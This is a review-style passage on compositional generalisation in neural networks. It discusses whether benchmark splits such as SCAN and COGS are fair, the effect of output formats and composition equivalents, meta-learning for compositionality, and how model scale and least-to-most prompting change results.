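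A recurrent network, a convolutional network and a Transformer, none with built-in compositional structure, all generalised better as entropy rose. A control experiment showed that the number of distinct training examples did not explain the improvement. The held-out verb never appeared in the first phrase at any level of entropy, so the networks still had to use it in a new position. Wold and colleagues also ran Gordon and colleagues' equivariant model, which can solve the task even at low entropy.

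### Adding variety by augmentation

Data augmentation creates new training examples by altering existing ones, and several methods work by adding variety. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *From SCAN to Real Data*, gave each SCAN verb ten invented synonyms, such as "jump_0" for "jump". Standard recurrent, convolutional and Transformer networks could use each new word in new commands after one training example containing it. The recurrent network got 99.92 per cent right, and cutting the training set from 235,002 examples to 16,736 made almost no difference. The task was easier than the "jump" split because each new word shared its action with a verb that appeared in many training commands.

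In *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) made altered copies of every word in SCAN, so that "walk left twice" also appears as "walk2 left2 twice2" with matching new actions. Another method, GECA, instead swaps fragments that occur in the same surroundings. Its fragments are at most two words long, so according to Moisio and colleagues it can't identify "a cat on a mat" as a noun phrase like "a cat".

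Moisio and colleagues also warn that good scores from augmentation may not reflect generalisation. Some methods generate test examples and add them to the training set, so the network no longer has to generalise. A method that swaps words within a class needs a person or an algorithm to decide first which words are interchangeable. An equivariant network uses the same knowledge, but has it built into its layers instead of supplied through the data.

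### How far this weakens the case for architecture

The results contradict the strongest claim about architecture, that standard networks cannot generalise to new combinations without built-in structure. Redhardt and colleagues' perceptrons have hardly any built-in structure, yet they generalised to most of an exponentially large family. The Transformer that reached 92.4 per cent on modified subjects is the clearest counterexample, because no change to the Transformer's basic design or depth had solved that case.

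The evidence still supports a weaker claim, that architecture determines how much a network can learn from limited variety. Redhardt and colleagues found that a Transformer needed fewer distinct training tasks than the perceptron on the hyperteacher tasks, and they concluded that architectural priors matter for data efficiency. On SQOOP, the tree-structured network was nearly perfect with only one partner per object in training. The AM parser and LeAR handled most modified subjects in COGS without any of the constructions that Moisio and colleagues had to add to the training data, although the output formats differed slightly.

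In Uselis and colleagues' experiments, plain networks learned to recombine attributes, but only when training left out few of the combinations. A researcher who can collect three quarters of all combinations has less need for a network that generalises to the rest. It is also hard to know how varied a training set is when the data are not artificial. Redhardt and colleagues could control coverage because they wrote the process that generated their tasks. That process is mostly unknown for real data, and they consider it an open problem to find real training sets that support compositional generalisation.

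## When a held-out combination is a fair and real test

Moisio and colleagues raised a Transformer's score on COGS sentences with a prepositional phrase in the subject from about 2 to 92 per cent by varying the training data. A low score on a held-out combination can therefore come from the training set as much as from the network. Some researchers argue that this test is unfair because the COGS training data gives no evidence for the expected answer. High scores need checking too, since a network can sometimes get a new combination right without combining its parts.

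### A lookup table as the standard

*Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) defines fairness using a very simple learner. For each training example, the learner receives the tree of functions that computes the answer, along with the correct value at every step. It stores each step in a table, such as "not, applied to false, gives true". To answer a new example, it works up the tree and looks up each step. A training set is fair if the learner answers every new example correctly, which it will if the set includes each function applied to every input that function can receive.

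In their small example, each sentence has the form "P implies *u* Q". P and Q are each true (T) or false (F), and *u* is either "not" or "same", which leaves Q unchanged. There are eight such sentences, and these four make a fair training set:

| Training sentence | Pair that "implies" receives |
|---|---|
| T implies same F | T, F |
| T implies not F | T, T |
| F implies not T | F, F |
| F implies same T | F, T |

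"Not" and "same" each occur with both truth values, and "implies" receives all four pairs. The learner can therefore work out the new sentence "T implies not T", because "not T" gives F and "T implies F" is false. If "T implies same T" replaced the last sentence, "implies" would never receive the pair F, T, so the learner would have no example of its output for that pair.

Half the sentences are enough because "implies" depends only on truth values, not on the words that produced them. Whether a test is fair therefore depends on what each function passes to the next. In SQOOP at *k* = 1, the training questions apply "left of" to only 36 pairs of objects, but the locations of those objects cover the whole picture. The test is therefore fair to a learner that compares locations but not to one that compares objects.

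A fair test can still be hard. In a test by Geiger and colleagues, a network reads two sentences, such as "every tall kid happily kicks every rock" and "no tall kid does not kick some large rock", and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The three answers were equally common. The networks also trained on the correct relations between the parts of the sentences, since the lookup learner gets these too. An LSTM reached 98.4 per cent on the training set but 52.5 per cent on new pairs. A network that combined the two sentences along a single tree got 80.2 per cent on new pairs, and a version with a richer way of combining parts got 90.3 per cent. The LSTM's failure counts against it because the training data were sufficient.

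### Prepositional phrases in subjects

The COGS case fails this standard. In training, the rule that joins a subject to a verb phrase never receives a noun phrase such as "the cake on the table", so the lookup table has no entry for "The cake on the table burned". Moisio and colleagues point out that the two cases of deep nesting also fail the standard.

*ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) had already raised this doubt. A learner that sees prepositional phrases only in objects could reasonably conclude that they can appear only there, since languages have many such restrictions. In English, for example, "the cat is asleep" is fine but "the asleep cat" is not, so a learner that assumed "asleep" behaves like "sleepy" would be wrong.

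Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, made the stronger claim that the task is ill-posed. They compared it with a lexical case that networks solve easily, in which the name "Paula" appears in training only as an isolated word with its meaning. Using the revised data set from the *ReCOGS* paper, they changed the training data in three ways and retrained a small Transformer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

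| Change to the training data | Test | Without change | With change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paula" gets a meaning shaped like a verb's | "Paula" as subject | 92 | 3 |
| No name ever appears as a subject | "Paula" as subject | 92 | 22 |
| Phrases with "beside" appear in subjects | Prepositional phrases in subjects | 4 | 87 |

Their explanation is that the network needs two kinds of evidence. The form of Paula's meaning shows that Paula is a name, and other names show where names can go. The COGS training set withholds the second kind of evidence, about where a phrase can go, for prepositional phrases. Jabbar and colleagues conclude that designers should work out in advance how a learner could reach the right answer from the training data, and that a task is not well-posed if no such route exists or if several routes lead to different answers.

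Moisio and colleagues reply that the argument treats a sufficient condition as a necessary one. Geiger and colleagues label their definition a sufficient condition for fairness, but a few lines later call it a minimal requirement. A training set that includes every input to every function certainly contains enough information, but a set with gaps may also contain enough. Moisio and colleagues add that the experiments show only that one case is harder than another, and that adding "beside" phrases to subjects turns a structural test into a lexical one.

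Their own 92 per cent result supports the reply. Their training set had no prepositional phrases in subjects, so the lookup learner would still have failed, yet the Transformer mostly succeeded. But that result doesn't vindicate the original COGS training set, which is much less varied.

The data leave the answer open in every held-out test, as the ninety phrases about coloured animals showed, so that alone can't make a test unfair. Fairness depends on whether the data favour a rival rule that a sensible learner might adopt. "Brown things are never cats" is an unlikely rule, whereas "prepositional phrases follow the verb" is the kind of rule that real languages have.

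Experiments with people might settle which rule is more natural. In a 2024 experiment by Najoung Kim and Paul Smolensky, adults learned a small invented language in which adjectives modified only objects, then described scenes that called for a modified subject. They produced modified subjects significantly more often than chance. Jabbar and colleagues object that adults, unlike a network trained from scratch, bring a lifetime of language to the task. They would rather compare people with pretrained models, whose training data includes ordinary text with prepositional phrases in subjects.

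The results of parsers with built-in grammar depend heavily on what the parser assumes. The AM parser, whose operations ignore whether a word combines to its left or its right, got 78 per cent on modified subjects. The parser in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* distinguishes the two directions. It scored 100 per cent on all 18 lexical cases of COGS but zero on modified subjects, because its training data never included the operation in the required direction. Transformers can in principle handle modified subjects, since *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) solves them with a hand-written program that a Transformer could run.

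So the case mainly tests whether a learner assumes that subjects and objects are the same kind of slot before it has evidence that they are. This is a reasonable way to test whether a network shares a human bias, but a poor way to test whether it can learn from evidence. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) drew a conclusion about a whole class of models from the low scores, which this case is too narrow to support.

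### What the output format adds

A network can also fail because of how it has to write the answer. COGS numbers its variables by word position and accepts only an exact match, so a formula that used x₇ throughout in place of x₄ would be marked wrong even though its meaning is the same.

*ReCOGS* changed the format of the outputs without changing their meanings. Deleting the letter "x" and the underscore from every variable raised a Transformer's accuracy from 62.4 to 81.1 per cent on sentences whose object was a name seen only on its own in training. In the original training outputs, a comma came before an "x" 44,846 times and before "Emma", the most common name, 4,279 times. The network had therefore learned a strong tendency to write "x" after a comma, even where a name belonged.

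Variable numbering explains much of the trouble with deep nesting. Longer sentences need higher variable numbers, and some never occur in training, so the network has no useful representation of them. The researchers joined training examples end to end and renumbered the variables. This added no deeper nesting, but both their LSTM and their Transformer then did far better on deeply nested sentences than any published sequence-to-sequence model had.

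The gain was smaller for modified subjects. In training, prepositional phrases appear only with fairly high numbers, because they modify only objects, which come late in the sentence. The researchers shifted the numbers by moving some objects to the front of the sentence and inserting the filler word "um" in places, and the Transformer's accuracy rose from 0 to 20.5 per cent. Participial phrases such as "a leaf painting the spaceship" raised it to 82.7 per cent when they shared the output label for prepositional phrases. But as Moisio and colleagues note, "painting" then behaves just like another preposition, so that version no longer tests structure.

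The revised data set, also called ReCOGS, gives variables random numbers and accepts any consistent renaming. "Table(46) AND sturdy(46)" matches "table(1) AND sturdy(1)", but "table(46) AND sturdy(7)" doesn't, because it describes a table and a separate sturdy thing. On modified subjects, the LSTM's average accuracy was 13.4 per cent and the Transformer's was 4.5 per cent. Overall accuracy was lower than with the original numbering, so COGS's format had made some things easier as well as others harder.

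A simpler output format can also remove part of the task. One popular version of COGS has no variables, so its formula for "A zebra needs to walk" means that a zebra needs a zebra to walk, and the two may be different animals. High scores on that version partly reflect an easier task.

Even the order of the terms in the output formula can affect results. Moisio and colleagues tested Transformers on SLOG questions such as "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?", a type missing from the training data. In the correct formula, a question mark fills the recipient's place. When the terms followed the order of the sentence, 63.2 per cent of the outputs had more than one question mark. When the researchers put "jacket" before the roles that refer to it, the figure fell to 18.1 per cent.

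### New sequences that compute old functions

A test can also be easier than it looks. Suppose "filter" keeps only the vowels in a string, and "mode" returns the most common letter, taking the alphabetically first if there is a tie. For "banana", applying the two functions in either order gives "a". The two orders agree whenever the most common letter is a vowel. They differ for "banner", where mode gives "n" and filter then leaves nothing, while filter followed by mode gives "a". *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* calls such sequences composition equivalents, because they compute the same function, at least on many inputs. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a network can succeed by reusing a function it has already learned whole.

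The study trained small Transformers on sequences of up to six functions. Direct models learned only the final output, while step-by-step models also learned the result after each function. In a control task, each function was a random substitution that replaced every letter with another. No two sequences of substitutions gave the same result, and direct models scored exactly 0 per cent on new sequences, even those with only two functions. Step-by-step models were nearly perfect. Direct models also became nearly perfect when the researchers padded the sequences with a function that does nothing, because the same substitutions then appeared in training and testing with the padding in different places.

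The direct models scored zero even though the training data contained enough information to work out the held-out pairs. If A, B, C and D are four of the substitutions and "C then D" is held out, a learner can do "C then B", undo "A then B", and then do "A then D". B and A cancel, which leaves "C then D". Training on 24 of the 30 possible pairs nearly always supplies such a chain. The lookup learner would still fail without the intermediate values, so this is another case where the data determine the answer without meeting Geiger and colleagues' condition.

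For the string functions, the researchers ran pairs of sequences on 1,000 random inputs and linked any two that agreed on at least 1 per cent of them. Linked sequences formed a class. They then varied the share of test sequences that had a classmate in training:

δ = (test sequences with an equivalent in training) / (all test sequences)

With six functions, direct models' accuracy rose from nearly 0 per cent at δ = 0 to about 80 per cent at δ = 1. The low threshold of 1 per cent matters because stricter ones missed many weaker matches that still helped the models. When the researchers counted two sequences as equivalent only if they agreed on 95 per cent of inputs, accuracy was still 84 per cent on the split that supposedly had no equivalents.

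Members of a class tend to end in the same functions, so keeping a whole class out of training also removes some endings, which may explain part of the fall at δ = 0. The substitution task doesn't have this problem, so its zero is the stronger evidence.

Step-by-step training gave more reliable results, but it didn't rule out shortcuts. On the string functions, these models sometimes wrote a wrong intermediate result and still got the final answer right. On the substitutions, the intermediate result and the final answer always agreed.

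The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open language model, to predict the output of short programs from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, and tested it on nine problems that each had six different solutions. Accuracy rose substantially when four of the six solutions were in the training data, and barely changed for most problems when none were. Replacing the function names with random strings made no difference, so the model had not just linked each name to its outputs. The researchers could not control many of the ways in which the solutions varied, and they don't claim that equivalence explains the whole gain.

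### Module coverage

A split can also be harder than it looks if module coverage is poor, so that functions turn up in unfamiliar positions or next to unfamiliar neighbours. For sequences of *n* functions, the study measures the mismatch in position as

D_pos = (1/*n*) Σⱼ Σ_f *p*ⱼ(*f*) ln( *p*ⱼ(*f*) / *r*ⱼ(*f*) )

where *p*ⱼ(*f*) is the share of test sequences with function *f* in position *j*, and *r*ⱼ(*f*) is the share of training sequences. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the shares are equal. Suppose only "sort" and "filter" occur in the first position. If "sort" takes it 10 per cent of the time in testing and 50 per cent in training, the sum is 0.37. If it takes it 90 per cent of the time in training, the sum is 1.76. If a function never occurs in some position in training but does in testing, the divergence is infinite. A second measure, D_pair, applies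 the same formula to pairs of neighbouring functions.

Accuracy fell steadily as D_pos rose, for both step-by-step and direct models. Relative position encoding made step-by-step models less sensitive to D_pos, especially on the substitutions. Unusual neighbours did little harm there unless some pairs were missing from training.

Skewing the positions also left fewer distinct sequences to train on, 50 instead of 360 in the most extreme case. The researchers therefore trained comparison models on equally few sequences without the skew. Coverage still mattered for the string functions, though less than in the original comparison, and it accounted for nearly all the drop in performance on the substitutions.

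### Tests that leave out part of the problem

In most tests of systematic generalisation, the input specifies which operations to combine. SCAN's "jump twice" gives both the action and the repetition, so the network only has to carry them out. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026) introduces TranSGrid, a task in which the network has to find the operations itself. It receives two six-by-six boards of digits and must write a sequence of actions that turns one into the other. Each action shifts or swaps rows or columns, or rotates a two-by-two block, and any sequence that works counts as correct.

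They trained seven Transformers, the largest with 88 million parameters, on 30 million examples with up to nine actions. The ordinary test set came from the same procedure but had up to twelve actions per sequence. The TranSGrid test had the same lengths but also used twelve special combinations of three to five actions that mostly cancel out, leaving only a few digits moved. The largest model solved 79.6 per cent of the ordinary test and 55.3 per cent of TranSGrid. On TranSGrid problems with nine to twelve actions, it solved 15.8 per cent. The gap between the two tests was also large among problems with nine actions or fewer, so length doesn't explain it.

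Qi and colleagues then simplified the task in two ways. In one variant, the actions worked on separate parts of the board, so they hardly interacted. In the other, which they named after SCAN, the model received every correct action except the last. The table gives the largest model's results in per cent, with one attempt and with eight.

| Test | One answer | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 79.6 | 80.2 |
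| TranSGrid | 55.3 | 61.6 |
| Actions kept apart | 78.4 | 79.9 |
| All but the last action given | 65.3 | 78.4 |

Qi and colleagues conclude that either simplification brings scores back to roughly the ordinary level, but this holds fully only for the variant with separate actions. When the actions are given, scores recover to that level only with eight attempts. With one attempt, the largest model closed less than half the gap.

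The results show that interactions between operations are a separate difficulty, which SCAN and PCFG mostly leave out. But TranSGrid tests search as well as composition. A six-by-six board allows 86 moves, so there are about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ sequences of nine moves. Even a program with an exact model of every action would have to search for a sequence that works, so failing TranSGrid is weaker evidence of a failure to compose than failing "jump twice" is.

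### What a sound split needs

A designer can start by running the lookup learner on the training set. If it succeeds, missing information can't explain a network's failure. If it fails, the designer needs another reason to expect success, such as a chain of deductions like the one for "C then D", or evidence that people can do the task from the same examples. For COGS's modified subjects, neither has yet settled whether the test is fair.

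The next check is whether the test functions are really new. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* recommends counting a combination as unseen only if no training combination computes the same function. Among earlier benchmarks, SCAN's "jump" split meets this condition, because the only training command that produces JUMP is "jump" itself. SQOOP does not fully meet it, because "A left of B" and "B right of A" always have the same answer. At *k* = 1 this affects at most 144 of the 4,896 test questions, or 3 per cent. At *k* = 18 it affects about half, so high scores there are weaker evidence of composition than at *k* = 1.

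Coverage should also match, unless the researcher means to test unfamiliar positions, in which case they should report the divergence alongside the score. Scoring should accept every output with the right meaning. The data set also needs a separate validation set of new combinations, as Csordás and colleagues recommend.

Even a careful split tests only part of what composition involves. Moisio and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison which found that benchmarks meant to measure compositional generalisation rank the same models in different orders. A claim that one architecture generalises better than another therefore needs support from several benchmarks.

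## Training for composition and large pretrained models

Lake and Baroni proposed several remedies for the failures on SCAN, including training a network on many small problems with similar rules, which does not require changing the network's design. Large pretrained language models are also standard networks, and they can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, although nobody chose their training text to teach composition. Both approaches have produced near-perfect scores on SCAN, but people supplied part of the structure through the practice problems or the prompt.

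### One episode of meta-learning

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, developed their proposal into a method called meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). The network is a standard Transformer with about 1.4 million parameters. It trains on a stream of small tasks, called episodes, and each episode has its own invented language. Study examples show the language in use, and the network then has to answer queries in it. The episode that Lake and Baroni used for testing includes these meanings:

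| Input | Output | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| dax | RED | a colour word |
| wif | GREEN | a colour word |
| lug | BLUE | a colour word |
| dax fep | RED RED RED | "fep" repeats a colour three times |
| wif blicket dax | GREEN RED GREEN | "blicket" alternates two colours |
| dax kiki lug | BLUE RED | "kiki" reverses the order of its two sides |

Suppose the query is "wif blicket dax kiki lug". Other study examples show that "kiki" applies to whole phrases, so the answer takes three steps:

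1. "Wif blicket dax" gives GREEN RED GREEN.
2. "Lug" gives BLUE.
3. "Kiki" puts the right side before the left, which gives BLUE GREEN RED GREEN.

In training, a program generates the languages. It picks four words to stand for one colour each and three words to act as functions, and it gives each function a random rule for repeating or rearranging its arguments. It then generates 14 study examples and 10 queries. The Transformer receives all the study examples with one query, and training adjusts its parameters to bring its answer closer to the correct one. The Transformer must also reproduce the outputs of the study examples.

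The next episode has a different grammar. In one that Lake and Baroni use as an illustration, "lug" is a function that turns "*u* lug *x*" into *x u x u u*, so memorising that "lug" means BLUE does not help. Across 100,000 grammars, only the procedure of working out what each word does from the study examples and applying that to the query stays the same. After training, the parameters are fixed, so the network can learn a new language only from the study examples in its input.

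### Comparison with people

The test episode came from the coloured-circle experiment that Lake, Linzen and Baroni reported in 2019. The 25 people who passed the attention checks gave exactly the right answer 80.7 per cent of the time, and 72.5 per cent of the time when the answer was longer than any output they had studied. The most systematic of ten MLC networks got every query right when it gave its most probable answer. When Lake and Baroni instead sampled its answers according to their probabilities, it got 82.4 per cent right overall and 77.8 per cent right on the longer outputs. The same Transformer trained in the ordinary way on the 14 study examples got nothing right in any of ten runs.

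The network's overall accuracy was close to people's partly by design. Lake and Baroni made a fifth of the training targets deliberate mistakes of the kinds people make, such as giving every word exactly one circle, and chose that share to match people's error rate. Their mixes of errors were less alike, with one-circle-per-word answers making up 56.3 per cent of the network's errors and 24.4 per cent of people's. A symbolic model that started with the right grammar and the same biases predicted people's answers about as well as the network did. The network predicted them better in an experiment where 29 people guessed the meanings of seven instructions without any examples. It could learn habits from some participants' guesses that helped it predict the others', whereas the symbolic model had only the biases its designers gave it.

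### SCAN and COGS

SCAN and COGS each have one fixed language, so Lake and Baroni created variety by shuffling meanings. For each SCAN episode, they took commands from the training set and randomly swapped the words "jump", "run", "walk", "look", "left" and "right" with one another, then did the same with the six actions. "Jump" could mean RTURN in one episode and LOOK in the next, while "twice" and "around" kept their meanings. In COGS they shuffled nouns, names and some verbs within their classes. They didn't shuffle anything at test time, and on the "jump" split one study example always paired "jump" with JUMP.

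The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. Both columns are for standard Transformers.

| Test | Ordinary training | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 0.73 | 99.78 |
| SCAN, "around right" | 48.87 | 99.96 |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0.00 | 99.94 |
| COGS, 18 lexical cases | 93.92 | 99.13 |

The gains on SCAN are very large. On COGS, most of the improvement over the original scores came from training longer with ordinary methods, as Csordás and colleagues had found.

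MLC got nothing right on SCAN's length split or on the three structural cases in COGS. Lake and Baroni attribute these failures to productivity, which they consider largely separate from systematicity. That explanation is reasonable for long commands and deeply nested sentences, but not for sentences like "The cake on the table burned", which is no longer than many training sentences and only puts a familiar kind of phrase in a new position. MLC's failure on such sentences is a failure of systematic generalisation.

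### The episodes supply the structure

MLC leaves the network's architecture unchanged but builds knowledge about the task into its training. To shuffle SCAN, the researcher has to know which words are interchangeable. Exchanging "walk" and "jump" turns the training command "walk twice" into "jump twice", so the network practises "jump" in the positions that the split was meant to withhold, though the word's meaning keeps changing. Gordon and colleagues built the same knowledge into the layers of their equivariant network. MLC needs slightly less of it, because the network isn't told which action belongs to which word. Lake and Baroni add that a learner could plausibly discover classes such as "common noun" from the contexts in which words appear.

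The invented grammars are restricted too. Every colour word stands for exactly one circle, no function ignores an argument, and a function's name always comes after its argument or between its two arguments. Willkomm and colleagues examined the 200 grammars that Lake and Baroni had set aside for validation. In 178, the three functions' combination of rule forms also occurred in training. Another 21 combined known forms in new ways, and only one contained a form that did not occur in training. A network could therefore do well by recognising a familiar form and filling in new words.

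They trained their own copy of the MLC Transformer, which got 95.2 per cent of the validation queries right, and then varied the queries and study examples in ways the validation set did not:

- As queries grew from two words to eight, all within the range of training, accuracy fell from 98.4 to 64.5 per cent.
- A network trained with 15 study examples per episode got 88 per cent right when it had 25 at test time, but 41 per cent when it had 40. More evidence made it worse.
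- Accuracy was only 13 to 45 per cent on functions that took three arguments, dropped one, or had their name in an unfamiliar place. The study examples demonstrated these functions as often as the familiar kinds.
- When the study examples together implied that "dax" meant BLUE YELLOW, the network reproduced all of them correctly but still answered "dax" with a single circle.

Lake and Baroni concluded that MLC works only when a new episode resembles the training episodes, so failures on new rule forms are expected. Another of Willkomm and colleagues' experiments is harder to explain this way, because it used only familiar rule forms and lengths. The study examples showed a function *f* that reverses its arguments, a function *g* that keeps them in order, and the two combined in both orders. The network answered queries with three uses of *f* perfectly. When *g* came between two uses of *f*,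 it got none right, and most of its answers were what three uses of *f* would have produced. Yet when the researchers posed the inner part and the outer step as separate queries, it got both right in 98.8 per cent of cases. A version trained without the deliberate human-like mistakes failed in the same way.

Woydt and colleagues had found a similar failure in the network that Lake and Baroni released. In one validation episode, the only study example with the word for "twice" also contained the word for "thrice", and the network kept confusing the two. It answered 41 per cent of the episode's queries correctly.

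These results limit how far MLC counts against Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Woydt and colleagues point out that contradicting it would take a training method that reliably produces systematic networks, not just a single such network. MLC reliably teaches a Transformer to put new words into practised patterns, which ordinary training on SCAN does not, but it doesn't reliably teach the network to combine two rules that it can apply separately. Nobody knows how people would do on Willkomm and colleagues' harder queries, and it hasn't been tested whether a wider range of practice grammars would remove the failure or only move it to other cases.

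### Spatial puzzles

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied MLC to puzzles on ten-by-ten grids of coloured cells. Each episode has three hidden rules, one for a shape, one for a colour and one for the presence of a particular neighbouring object. For example, L-shaped objects might move down one cell, green objects might flip, and any object that shares its grid with a grey diagonal might grow upwards. A green L would then move and flip. The network receives 12 study examples, six with one feature and six with two, and has to transform an object with all three.

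The researchers kept some sets of three transformations for testing. Training might include moving, rotating and flipping together, for instance, and testing might include moving, rotating and growing. A network with 5.7 million parameters got 86.7 per cent of the test grids exactly right, averaged over four ways of splitting the data (with a standard deviation of 6.0 points). On the one split where the researchers also tested language models, the scores were:

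| Model | Examples with one and two features | Three examples of the exact combination |
|---|---|---|
| MLC network | 78.3 | 99.9 |
| Specialised puzzle model, 8 billion parameters | 0.7 | 95.7 |
| The same, after extra training on the study examples | 78.2 | not run |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 0.5 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.7 | 30.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 22.3 |

The last column shows that the language models' low scores in the middle column don't come only from trouble with grids. But the comparison is uneven, because the MLC network was trained on about 83,000 episodes of this one kind of puzzle, while the general-purpose models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, were given only a prompt. The scores are evidence that such training works, but they don't show what later language models can do.

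The network was also much better at combining three transformations after training on pairs of them than after training only on single ones. Its average accuracy fell to 21.0 per cent (with a standard deviation of 19 points) without the six two-feature examples, but only to 75.3 per cent without the six one-feature examples.

### Model size and three ways of adapting a model

Pretrained models get their practice from ordinary text, and researchers have to adapt them to tasks such as COGS. Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, compared three ways to do so:

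- Fine-tuning continues training on the new task and adjusts all the parameters.
- Prompt tuning freezes the model and trains only a small number of added parameters that steer it.
- In-context learning changes no parameters. The model reads a few worked examples in its prompt, much as the MLC network reads its study examples.

T5 models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters were fine-tuned and prompt-tuned, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters were fine-tuned, and PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters were used with in-context learning. The tests were compositional splits of COGS, CFQ, GeoQuery and SMCalFlow-CS, the last of which contains requests to a calendar assistant.

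With fine-tuning, larger models did no better than smaller ones, or did worse, on every data set except CFQ. Prompt tuning benefited more from size and sometimes beat fine-tuning. In-context learning improved consistently with size, but on most splits even the largest model did worse than a much smaller fine-tuned one. With examples chosen for their similarity to the question, PaLM with 540 billion parameters got 65.0 per cent on COGS's new combinations, compared with 85.9 per cent on familiar ones. On the hardest CFQ splits it got about 8 per cent, compared with 57.5 per cent on familiar combinations.

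The errors partly explain why fine-tuned models didn't improve with size. Asked to schedule a meeting "with my team", the smallest T5 correctly looked up the team's members, while the largest created an event with the subject "Team Meeting". The training set had many calendar requests but few that combined the calendar with the organisation chart. On a GeoQuery split, the largest T5 translated "flows through" as "is located in", because "river" came before that relation 51 times in training and before the correct one only 4 times. In 72 per cent of its errors on this split, the wrong sequence of three symbols was more common in training than the correct one.

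The newest of the models behind these curves, PaLM, dates from 2022. Qiu and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and their main results on COGS use the simplified output format without variables. The finding most relevant to later models is the upward curve for in-context learning, which is how people normally use language models. Qiu and colleagues also noticed that the examples most similar to a request may not be the most useful. For "Schedule a meeting with my manager", the model may learn less from "Schedule a meeting with Alex" than from "Who is my manager", which shows how to look up a manager.

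### Least-to-most prompting

In the same year, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, raised a pretrained model's score on SCAN's length split from 16.7 to 99.7 per cent by changing only the prompt. In their method, the model first breaks a problem into simpler ones and then solves them in order, with its earlier answers in view. Eight examples in the first prompt show how to break up commands, and 14 in the second show how to translate them. For "look around right thrice and walk twice", the model lists four parts and works through them:

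1. "Look right" gives RTURN LOOK.
2. "Look around right" repeats that answer four times, which makes 8 actions.
3. "Look around right thrice" repeats the new answer three times, which makes 24.
4. "Walk twice" gives WALK WALK.

To answer the full command, the model joins its last two answers into a sequence of 26 actions, which is longer than any output in the length split's training set. At each step, the model only has to apply one word to something it has already worked out. It writes repetitions in programming notation, such as "× 4", to keep the text short, and a script expands them afterwards.

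The researchers compared this with ordinary prompting, whose examples show only commands and answers, and with chain-of-thought prompting, whose examples also spell out the reasoning. The table gives percentage accuracy on the length split for three OpenAI models of the time. The scores for text-davinci-002 come from a random sample of 100 commands.

| Prompting method | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-001 |
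|---|---|---|---|
| Least-to-most | 99.7 | 76.0 | 60.7 |
| Chain of thought | 16.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | 16.7 | 6.0 | 0.4 |

The best model made 13 mistakes. In one of them, it correctly worked out that "run around right" repeats a step four times, but gave nine repetitions instead of twelve for "run around right thrice". Chain-of-thought prompting used the same 14 translation examples, so the gain over it came from breaking up the command and reusing the answers.

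However, people designed that breakdown. The eight examples show the model how to divide SCAN's commands into parts, as the tree layout did for SQOOP's questions, and Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 translations to cover the meaning of every kind of command. One of the translated commands is "jump left", which SCAN's "jump" split leaves out of training. Zhou and colleagues report the same accuracy on all the other splits, but a prompt that contains "jump left" no longer tests whether a model can use "jump" in longer commands after seeing it only on its own.

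CFQ questions are harder to break up, because a phrase can need different translations in different sentences. "Art director" may become a condition on someone's profession in one query and a link to a particular film in another. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* therefore adapted the method. The model first analyses the question's grammar through a series of prompts, and a program uses that analysis to pick 4 to 35 relevant examples from a pool of 1,000 training questions. The model then translates a series of simpler complete questions, such as "What was directed by M3", before the full one.

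This version of least-to-most prompting averaged 95.0 per cent on the three hardest CFQ splits, against 90.9 for the specialised parser LeAR, and drew its examples from about 1 per cent of the training data. On COGS, in the variable-free format, it scored 99.2 per cent. On a sample of 500 questions from one CFQ split, it scored 94.4 per cent, against 87.2 for chain-of-thought prompting and 80.8 for ordinary prompting. Even the 80.8 per cent is far above the 8 per cent that Qiu and colleagues got from PaLM. The two experiments differed in several ways. The higher score came from a model trained on computer code, and the researchers had also replaced the database's cryptic names with readable ones, removed redundant conditions and combined 16 answers by vote. Low scores on CFQ therefore depend heavily on how researchers set up the task.

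### Writing out the steps

Writing down intermediate results splits a composition into separate steps, each of which can be familiar even if the whole sequence is new. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tested this by training models on chains of operations such as reversing, rotating and removing duplicates. One operation appeared only in single-step examples, much like "jump" in SCAN. Models that had learned to write out every step stayed highly accurate on nine-step chains that included this operation. Models trained to give only the final answer did poorly whichever operation the researchers held out.

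On one task in *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), a model trained to answer directly failed completely on out-of-distribution questions, while one that wrote out its reasoning learned to generalise to them within 3,000 training steps. On some more complex problems, writing out the reasoning no longer helped. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a correct answer, is now a common way to improve written reasoning. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* found it most effective to train first on worked multi-step solutions that cover all the basic skills, and then to use reinforcement learning on combinations of skills that those solutions don't contain.

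Asking an already trained model to reason is less reliable. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) reports SCAN scores for ten open models, with worked examples in the prompt and no further training. Eight of them did worse when they wrote out their reasoning. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the ten, fell from 91.9 to 81.7 per cent, and Llama 3.1 405B from 84.4 to 81.7. Chain-of-thought prompting didn't help Zhou and colleagues' models either. Written steps seem to help when training or the prompt has shown the model which steps to take, and much less when the model has to choose them.

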